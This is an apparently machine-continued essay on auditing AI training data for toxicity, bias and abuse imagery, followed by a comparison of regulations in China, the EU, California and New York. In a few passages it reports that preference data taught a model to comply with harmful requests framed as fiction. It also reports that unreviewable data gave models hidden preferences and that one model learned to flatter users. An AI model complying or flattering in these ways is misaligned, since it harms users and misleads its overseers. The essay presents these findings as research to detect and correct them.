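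The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless they had additional safety measures. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then people had copied it widely, and Thiel had estimated in 2023 that probably thousands of models were derived from it, many adapted to produce explicit pictures.

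## What the findings say about the trained model, and what to do with them

Dataset audits matter mostly because people assume that a model will pick up the skews in its training data. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing the biases of datasets and models, and by retraining models on altered data.

### Comparing the data with the model

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to test whether bias in the dataset predicts bias in models. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they found the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

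They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. CLIP scores how similar a word is to an image, so for each word they calculated

bias = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation over all the images

They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produce 742,000 pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only the pictures that showed a single person whose perceived gender was clear, and again calculated the share of women.

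The dataset's bias predicted much of the variation in the models' bias. For CLIP, R² (the share of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for) was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which images of men and women the researchers used, and it was highest for images from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. An R² of 0.64 is a strong relationship, but the typical prediction error is still 60% of the error from guessing the average bias for every word (√(1 − 0.64) = 0.6).

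R² also doesn't measure how large the model's bias is. Suppose women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of a dataset's pictures for three occupations, and in 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures a model generates. R² is a perfect 1, yet the model has tripled the differences between the occupations.

A linear fit is also not a causal experiment, because nobody changed the data and trained a new model. The CLIP models learned from LAION-400M, so most of their bias probably came from something in that dataset, but not necessarily from the pairings the researchers counted. The word "nurse" may also appear near other words that captions use mostly for women, and CLIP could learn the association from those. Balancing the pictures of nurses by gender might then leave much of the bias in place.

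The Stable Diffusion result is weaker evidence that training data caused the bias. Those models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. A strong fit can therefore arise only because two datasets reflect the same patterns in web content.

The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because the words appeared with too few people who were not White. If a word appears in 100 captions and 3% of the pictures show Middle Eastern people, the estimate is based on three pictures. The link between Middle Eastern people and crime words in LAION-400M's captions may well carry over to models, but this study did not establish that.

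### Removing toxic sentences

Retraining a large model for every change to its data is too expensive for most researchers. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* instead trained a small model, similar to Google's BERT, on 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in this corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of them and agreed with the vast majority of the labels. They then trained the model on three altered versions of the corpus. They removed the toxic sentences from the first, had a language model rewrite them politely in the second, and removed an equal number of clean sentences from the third.

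The two bias tests each pair a stereotyped sentence or phrase with an alternative that contradicts the stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference.

Dropping the toxic sentences clearly lowered measured bias and slightly reduced the model's language ability. Dropping clean sentences reduced ability about as much but did not lower bias as much. More capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models, so without this control the fall in bias could have been a side effect of the lost ability.

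Rewriting the toxic sentences lowered bias surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the language model that did the rewriting added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible explanation is that they told it to preserve the meaning, and a polite version of an insult can still contain the stereotype.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of toxicity, though. Insults often name a group, so dropping toxic sentences probably also removed many mentions of the groups in the bias tests. Dropping random clean sentences would not do that. A better control would drop clean sentences that mention the same groups. The researchers also don't report repeating the experiment with different random seeds.

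It's also uncertain how well the result applies to larger models. The researchers tried about eight ways of reducing bias on both BERT and the small model, and the changes in bias and ability in one model had a correlation of 0.98 with those in the other. But they used canonical correlation, which picks the combination of measures that agrees best, so it tends to overstate agreement when there are few data points. BERT itself is tiny by current standards, and both bias tests are in English.

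### The costs of filtering

An earlier study showed that filtering out toxic text has costs as well. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of C4 and another corpus, the Pile. They removed documents that scored above various thresholds on Perspective, and also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. These are the results for question answering with C4:

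| Documents removed | Data left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after extra training on that task. Models trained on inversely filtered data recognised it best.

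Having less data is probably not the only reason for the lower question-answering scores, though Longpre and colleagues note it as a possible cause. Removing the most toxic 5% of documents lowered the score, whereas removing the least toxic 8% raised it. A filter for low-quality text removed over half of C4 and still raised the average score by 0.7%. These differences are small, however, and could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

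The quality filter also made the models' output more toxic. Consistent with this, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality filters tend to keep sentences that toxicity filters would flag. The books in the Pile scored high for quality but also contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the models' output, so they may have overstated how much filtering helps.

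### Adding toxic text on purpose

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually train it further to be helpful and polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model easier to correct at this stage. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice.

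They tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, in which a program finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a test with many prompts about minority groups:

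| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but after every correction it was less toxic. The benefit usually peaked when 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the data. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing other abilities. In support, they found that simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan.

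The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also nearly halved the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token in ordinary text. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the C4 model, because they harmed predictions about equally. With that steering, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on Toxigen and the C4 model 19.8, but their scores on RealToxicityPrompts were almost the same, at 14.3 and 13.3. The DPO result is more convincing, because the 4chan model did much better on both tests with almost the same prediction accuracy.

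Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models trained with 4chan data were also trained on more text in total. They didn't train a model with an equal amount of polite forum text, which would have shown whether the benefit came from toxicity or from more conversation. They also describe C4 as almost completely clean, whereas Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of its pages toxic. So the experiment compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and doesn't show what would happen with none.

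### How these results fit together

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that more toxic data makes an uncorrected model write more toxic text and recognise toxicity better, and so did Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues add that a model that recognises toxicity better can be easier to correct. The BabyLM researchers measured a preference for stereotypes before any correction, so their result is compatible with both.

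The best amount of toxic text therefore depends on how people will use the model. A developer who releases an uncorrected model has a good reason to filter. For a model that will moderate comments, filtering could remove the examples it most needs. For a chatbot that will receive a lot of further training, keeping some toxic text may help, but experiments on models with a billion parameters are not enough reason to make 4chan 10% of a large model's training data. Li and colleagues tested their models for toxicity and for resistance to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, but not for a preference for stereotypes, so a corrected model could have been polite and still preferred stereotypes.

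### What inspecting each item can miss

An auditor could read every document in a corpus and still miss some of what a model will learn. One sentence about a male surgeon is harmless, but a million of them, with few about female surgeons, can teach a model that surgeons are men. Counting can reveal this pattern if the auditor thinks to look for it. Some datasets also carry traits that neither people nor language models can spot by reading them. Even data that has passed a safety screen can make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

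In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to predict such effects before training. They used four datasets that make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, although the text appears unrelated to any of them. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing.

Their method has three steps. They run each training example through the model and record its internal activity at the last token. They average these records over the dataset. Then they ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activity as it answers:

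new activity = normal activity + α × dataset average

Here α controls the strength of the push. If the model now names pandas more often, the researchers predict that training on the data would have the same effect. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
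| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |

The method got the direction of the effect right three times out of four, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of values of α. An auditor could not do this as safely, because the results depend heavily on α. In one test with four training examples, the model named Reagan in 17.6% of answers when α was 2 and in none when it was 3.

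The predictions took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time needed to train Qwen3-14B, but the auditor has to know which question to ask. Each dataset also consisted entirely of biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary data.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't require the auditor to name a behaviour first. They developed it at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The method is designed for preference data like that used in DPO, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They run both answers through the model and use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into features, which roughly correspond to concepts such as religion or refusing a request. A feature scores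 +1 if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

If 50 of 1,000 pairs have a refusal only in the preferred answer and 200 have one only in the rejected answer, the average score is (50 − 200) / 1,000 = −0.15, so training should make the model refuse less often.

Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They trained a model on it and compared the features of the model's answers before and after training. Predictions about the dataset as a whole had an R² of 0.9, and those tied to particular kinds of prompt had 0.58. They took the test prompts from Dolci, so the method might do worse on prompts unlike those in the training data.

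The method found several problems. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request because the user had presented it as fiction, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also reports a stranger group of examples, stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training made the model write these stories enthusiastically, and it's hard to imagine anyone testing for that in advance. Goodfire is building the method into a product it sells, but others can check the examples because Dolci is public.

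This evidence concerns the later stages of training. Pretraining text has no preferred and rejected answers to compare, so someone auditing a corpus such as C4 could not use the main version of the method.

### Choosing a remedy

Developers have to remove illegal images whatever the effect on the model. For other material, removal has some experimental support but works best when the problem is confined to examples that the developer can find. In one experiment, Goodfire ranked preference data by how likely it was to teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Removing the top 30,000 examples, or swapping their preferred and rejected answers, reduced harmful responses more than doing the same with a language model's rankings. By contrast, when Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of objectionable fan fiction from Dolci, the model still became somewhat more willing to write it. They found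 a larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. Removal can also take out harmless text about women and minorities, as C4's blocklist did.

Tagging keeps toxic text in the training data but labels each text by its toxicity. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this idea, which they credit to Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023). One adds a toxicity score, and the other adds a sentence describing the text as toxic or non-toxic. Users then start their prompts with the non-toxic tag. This roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen, from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences, but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts. Users could presumably also request toxic text by using the toxic tag.

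Rebalancing is better suited to a skew between groups. The BabyLM researchers added a copy of every sentence that mentioned gender, with the genders swapped. This made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only a little. The result held in four runs with different random seeds. Having a language model randomly change the race and gender of people in the text reduced bias further and slightly improved the model's ability. The evidence for rebalancing a gender skew is stronger than the evidence for removing toxic text, though it comes from one small model.

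When a group hardly appears in a dataset, there is little to rebalance, so the obvious remedy is to add new data. These studies support that only indirectly, because none of them added text about an under-represented group and measured the result. Longpre and colleagues got their best question-answering scores from models trained on all or nearly all of the Pile's sources. They also found that leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the corpus, raised toxic output by around 4%, which suggests that even a small amount of the right text may help.

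Correcting a model after training costs less than pretraining it again, but the effect can be shallow. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on non-toxic text made models less toxic when they wrote freely, but some prompts still drew toxic answers. Li and colleagues cite later work in which DPO bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it. Shallow correction matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

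Newer methods change what the model gets rewarded for. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a penalty for an unwanted trait from the training reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × score for the trait

A larger λ gives a stronger correction. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the penalty was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing the bad examples only stops the model from learning from them, whereas a large enough penalty can teach it the opposite behavior. The penalty worked less well on narrow habits. The model had learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and no method produced a statistically significant reduction in this.

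A developer can also document the problem and accept it, which makes sense when the skew is small or every remedy would do more harm than the skew. Documentation is most useful if the data is public too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) points out that Goodfire could trace the loss of refusals to individual examples because the institute had published the Dolci data, the training recipe and copies of the model from each stage. This allowed outsiders to find a fault that the model's makers had missed and to test ways of fixing it, though publication didn't in itself make the model safer.

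## How often audits are run and what the rules require

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers audit their training data. The available evidence is the dates of published audits and a few surveys of what developers write about their data and models. It suggests that audits are usually done once, and that hardly anyone publishes them on a fixed schedule. Outside China, most rules require developers to describe their training data but not to examine it.

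### When audits happen

Outsiders have run most of the published audits of public datasets, and they choose when to do them. Dodge and colleagues published their audit of C4 two years after the web crawl that C4 was built from. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot almost every month, but the audits of it by Luccioni and Viviano and by Mendu and colleagues came out four years apart and used different methods.

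LAION-400M has had more attention than most datasets, with audits in 2021, 2023 and 2025, but each team asked a different main question.

Developers who audit their own data tend to do it around a release. NVIDIA, for example, published demographic counts for the data behind a model it released in August 2026. The best time to audit is before training, when the developer can still change the data. Amazon scanned web data for known abuse images before training, and Dolma's developers chose their toxicity thresholds while building the corpus.

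Some checks happen only after someone raises concerns. Stanford's researchers searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material because of such concerns, and LAION checked the dataset against lists of known images only after the researchers had reported their findings.

None of these auditors published a date for repeating the work. Companies may well regularly check data that outsiders can't see, so a lack of published audits doesn't prove that nobody is checking.

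### What developers report

Stranisci and Hardmeier chose their 55 technical reports mainly from models that ranked well on six public leaderboards. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted what they found into eight ways of keeping harmful text out of the data. Their table lists 37 models, and for ten of them, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they found no description of such filtering.

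Other reports mention filtering but give almost no detail. Google's report on its Gemma model mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but it doesn't say what threshold Google used, how much text was removed, or whom that text was about. By contrast, Dolma's developers published their filters and tested one of their classifiers on several dialects of English.

The survey is only indirect evidence about audits. A developer can run a filter without measuring what it removes or leaves behind, and can run an audit without mentioning it in a report. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so it also excludes several later generations.

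A larger survey covers more recent releases. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They scored each from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias and sensitive content, a category that covers toxicity. A vague mention earned 1 point, a result with little explanation 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it 3. These are the yearly averages, calculated from their quarterly scores:

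| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reporting on bias fell by a third between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed about the same. Reporting on sensitive content changed much less. In the third quarter of 2025 the bias score rose to 1.09, but that quarter included only 11 models, too few to show that reporting had recovered.

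The mix of developers also changes from year to year, which could produce a fall even if every company reported as much as before. Reuel and colleagues therefore compared releases from the same company, and scores on bias fell at both Meta and Google. Meta scored 3 for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, 1 for Llama 3, 0 for the next two releases and 1 for Llama 4. Google scored 3 for Gemini 1.5, 0 for Gemini 2.0 and 1 for Gemini 2.5.

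In interviews, developers gave reasons that fit these scores. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same developer said that companies often evaluate social impact only if the evaluations "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on toxicity because they see it as a risk to their reputation, while bias is less obvious to them. The interviews were not meant to be representative, but they suggest that voluntary reporting depends on what a company currently gains from it.

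Outsiders' evaluations scored higher across the seven topics, averaging 2.62 compared with 0.72 for the developers' own reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for evaluations, so nearly every item contained one, while a developer's report scored 0 on any topic it left out. The scores also combine tests of models with checks of data. Nobody has published a separate figure for dataset audits, and it would probably be lower.

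Researchers at Stanford University measure disclosure more broadly in their Foundation Model Transparency Index. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the December 2025 edition found the composition of training data to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. A better score on such an index would not necessarily mean more audits, because a company can disclose where its data came from without examining it.

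### Duties to describe data and duties to examine it

A duty to disclose makes a developer publish information about its data. A duty to audit makes somebody look for problems. Five sets of rules show the difference:

| Rule | Duty | How often |
|---|---|---|
| China's two standards | Sample each data source, filter all the data and check the result | Before and after collecting from each source, then "regularly" |
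| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examine the data behind high-risk systems for bias | No fixed interval |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Describe the training data of general-purpose models | Every six months if training continues, or sooner after a significant change |
| California's AB 2013 | Describe the training data of generative AI | At each release or substantial modification |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Have an independent auditor test a hiring tool's results | Every year |

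Only China's standards and Article 10 of the EU's law call for an audit of training data, and Article 10 doesn't apply yet.

### China's sampling rules

China issued two national standards in April 2025, and both took effect on 1 November that year. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, covers generative AI services for the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), numbered GB/T 45652, covers the data. Together they set out this procedure:

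1. Before collecting from a source, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it checks a sample again. If more than 5% fails, it must not train on data from that source.
3. It filters all the data it plans to use, with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. People check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
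5. Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass.

The services standard gives the figures from the last two steps in an appendix marked "for reference" and applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. The data standard gives them in its main text and applies them to the training data as a whole. Companies can do the assessment themselves or use an outside body.

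The services standard's reference appendix also recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. It should include at least 200 words for each of eight risks under the heading of socialist values and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination.

The 2024 draft of the data standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, contained the same figures for library size and weekly updates. The final text dropped them. It still requires keyword libraries, with separate tools for each language, but gives no minimum size or update interval. It also raised the minimum sample for checking how a company has filtered its data from 100 items to 1,000.

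Neither standard specifies how often a company should audit data it has already collected. The data standard requires "regular" safety assessments but doesn't define "regular". The weekly interval applies only to the keyword list, so a company could update the list every week without rechecking any data.

Both documents are recommended standards, as the "T" in their numbers indicates. Companies still have a reason to follow them, because the services standard is meant to support the registration and testing of AI services that could influence public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated that standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing so hard.

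### What a pass rate allows

A corpus can pass the manual check even if 4% of its items fail. In a corpus the size of Dolma, which has 4.4 billion documents, that is 176 million documents. A sample of 4,000 also has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a corpus slightly over the limit can pass by chance.

The software check depends even more on the choice of detector. Suppose that 4% of a corpus is harmful. A keyword list that catches half of it and has no false alarms will flag 2%, so the corpus just passes. A classifier that catches every harmful item but also flags 3% of the harmless ones would fail the same corpus, and even a clean one. A company that wants to pass therefore has a reason to choose a detector that misses harmful items. Using the same detector to filter the corpus and then to check it would also guarantee a pass.

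The 5% limit also has a weakness, because a "source" can be a single website, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. If a company treats a large crawl as one source, a site containing only pornography can get through as a small part of the total. The data standard makes this reading more likely because it requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Chinese text, for example, can have at most 100 sources, and very few websites are large enough to qualify. Mendu and colleagues labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl's pages toxic, so by their definition the entire unfiltered crawl would be under the limit.

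Content can also fail for many reasons other than toxicity. The standards list 29 risks that companies must look for in training data. These include promoting ethnic hatred and discrimination by gender, age or health, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Others are commercial, such as infringing copyright. Nobody could tell from a reported failure rate of 3% how much hate a company's data contained, because the company could have removed political criticism thoroughly and left most of the insults in place.

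The checks also cover one item at a time, so a corpus that hardly mentioned women could pass. The standards require several sources for each language and type of data, and a reasonable mix of Chinese and foreign material, but these requirements don't ensure a fair mix of people in the data.

Despite these faults, the Chinese standards are the most specific of the rules discussed here. They set sample sizes and pass marks, and they require checks while a company can still reject the data.

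### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers have to look for biases that are likely to endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They also have to prevent and correct these biases, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Article 10 doesn't give a sample size, a list of groups to compare or a date for repeating the work.

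The amendments also postponed this duty. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, so companies still have no agreed European method for examining data for bias.

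Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, so it wouldn't usually cover a pretraining corpus. A company that makes a general-purpose model has no duty under the article to audit its training data unless it also provides a high-risk system. The company that builds a hiring tool on that model does have duties, but it may never have seen the pretraining corpus.

Auditors who look for bias often need to know people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a of the EU AI Act now lets providers use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Providers must limit access to the data, keep other parties from seeing it, and record why they needed it.

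The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. Since 27 July 2026 it has also covered providers of other systems and models, and organisations that use AI. The article expressly creates no obligation for these added groups to look for bias. It only removes a legal obstacle for developers who want to run an audit.

The safeguards are reasonable, but they make audits harder to repeat or check. A provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period runs out. An auditor who repeats the audit a year later may have to collect the data again, possibly from different people, and then can't tell whether a different result comes from the dataset or the new sample. Outside researchers also can't inspect the original data.

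Another amendment gives makers of image generators an incentive to check their data. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It has also banned systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union mentions data cleaning as one possible safeguard, along with others such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. A company could therefore comply without auditing its training images, though that would be risky.

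The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, a developer that keeps training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a significant change. A developer can meet this deadline by listing its new sources without measuring what is in them.

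### California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics. According to Orr, these include the types of data, how the developer acquired them, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or filtered them. Developers must post the summary before Californians can use the system, and again before each substantial modification, including retraining that materially changes how the system works or performs.

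This trigger suits training data better than a yearly deadline would, because it applies when a developer may have changed the data. But the developer has to judge whether a modification is substantial, and outsiders who can't see the data will struggle to challenge that judgement.

The first summaries have been vague. OpenAI says in its summary that its training data come from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labelling and users. Orr points out that nobody can use such statements to compare how different datasets might affect particular groups. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

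Orr rightly argues that more detail about the contents of datasets would not be enough, because the public would still not know why developers chose those contents. For bias and toxicity, however, it matters more that a developer can answer all twelve questions without giving a single measurement of either. Disclosure can still lead to an audit if a developer names a public dataset that outsiders can download and examine, but not if the developer gives only a phrase such as "public internet sources".

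### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these rules that requires an audit every year, but the audit covers a tool's results, not the data it was trained on. An employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the audit's results.

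The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

The New York audit doesn't examine the training data. It would detect bias in a tool that learned from a balanced dataset but still favoured men, for example because it rewarded unbroken careers. It would pass a tool that learned from skewed data if the makers had corrected it to select men and women at equal rates. This is reasonable for a law that protects job applicants, but the audit doesn't show what to fix in the data.

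Yearly audits make sense for a hiring tool because the applicants keep changing, and the same software can treat this year's candidates differently from last year's. A snapshot of training data doesn't change, so the case for auditing it every year is weaker.

### Should audits follow a calendar?

The best argument for requiring audits at fixed intervals is that companies can't put them off. Reporting on bias declined while it was voluntary, and one developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues named regulation as a reason for running evaluations at all. A fixed interval also avoids disputes over which changes are substantial enough to require a new audit.

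A dataset is also worth rechecking for as long as people are downloading it, because later audits can find new problems. Child-protection organisations keep adding to their lists of known abuse images, so a picture that matched nothing last year may match this year. Better detectors can also find hateful content that older ones missed.

A yearly audit may come too late. If a company assembles a corpus in February, trains a model on it in April and audits the corpus in December, the audit can't improve that model's pretraining data. Common Crawl releases about a dozen snapshots a year, and auditing only one reveals little about the others. If neither the dataset nor the detector has changed, repeating the same count will give the same result.

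Cost is a weaker objection. Smaller research groups might struggle to spend roughly $7,500 a year labeling all of C4, but that is very little compared with the cost of training a large model.

Auditing each new version of the data before training is therefore better than auditing every dataset once a year. Scheduled audits are a useful supplement, mainly for checking images against updated lists of illegal material. China's standards come closest to requiring an audit of each new version, since they require checks whenever a company collects data from a new source. They would be stronger if they defined "regular" and made companies publish the results.

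## Repeating an audit so that results can be compared

To make the results of repeated audits comparable, an auditor keeps as much as possible the same from one round to the next and records whatever changes:

1. Fix the questions, and agree which results will lead to which actions.
2. Record the exact versions of the data and the instruments.
3. Choose the events that will trigger a new round.
4. When one happens, sample the new data.
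5. Rescore the anchor set, the fixed sample that reveals changes in the instruments.
6. Compare the results with those of earlier rounds.
7. Decide whether to accept, change or reject the data.
8. Record the decision, and check later that somebody carried it out.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published series of audits. The researchers applied the same procedure to the Chinese text in six Common Crawl snapshots, taken each February from 2021 to 2026. They sampled 1% of each, extracted the frequent strings of three or more Chinese characters, and had a language model sort these into categories using web searches. Adult content accounted for 24.7% in 2021, 55.9% in 2023, 28.0% in 2024 and 68.7% in 2026. Gambling fell from 5.3% to 0.2%.

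These are shares of strings, not of pages. Most ordinary Chinese words have only one or two characters, so leaving out short strings probably exaggerates the share of spam, which repeats long phrases. The swings are still large enough that an audit in 2024 would have been a poor guide to the 2026 crawl. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so Zhang and colleagues could use the same procedure on all six. Auditors who add one round at a time have to account for measurement tools that change between rounds.

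### Fixing the questions and recording the versions

Word lists go out of date, but Díaz and colleagues expect the questions behind them to stay the same. In the Chinese snapshots, the vocabulary of adult and gambling sites changed quickly from year to year, so an auditor who kept searching for the 2021 terms could have reported a decline when the sites had only changed their wording. It is better to update the list and run the new version on the old sample too.

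The record of the data should include the snapshot, the filters, the sampling method and what counted as a page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts only pages that Common Crawl fetched successfully and that contain at least 500 characters of readable text. These make up between 54.7% and 63.1% of the pages, depending on the crawl. If 2% of these readable pages were toxic in both the lowest and the highest crawl, an auditor who divided the number of toxic readable pages by all pages would get 1.09% for one and 1.26% for the other. The second figure is 15% higher, even though the share of readable pages that are toxic is the same.

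Auditors should record each instrument's model version, prompt, threshold, date and labelling instructions, and keep the raw scores as well as the verdicts. Hartmann and colleagues cite lm-evaluation-harness, a free program for testing language models, as a good example. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that prevents comparison with older results, and note the date and the reason.

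Auditors can also turn each finding into a test that a program can rerun. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent explore the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. The agent wrote seven rules meant to pick out groups of faulty documents, such as those with at least three matches on a profanity list. A native speaker labelled a sample from each group without knowing where the documents came from. The labels supported six of the rules, but the group picked out by the other rule had about as many faulty documents as a random sample.

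The rules take 0.7 seconds to run on the whole corpus because they use only information already stored with each document. But nobody knows their recall. One of them finds a network of machine-generated spam by its two web-hosting addresses, so if the spammers moved to another host, the rule would miss their spam and the problem would appear to have gone.

### What should trigger a new round

Different events call for different checks:

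| Trigger | First check |
|---|---|
| New crawl | Sample the new pages before adding them |
| New source | Sample that source on its own |
| Changed filter | Read documents that only one of the two filters removes |
| Complaint | Search the whole dataset for similar material |
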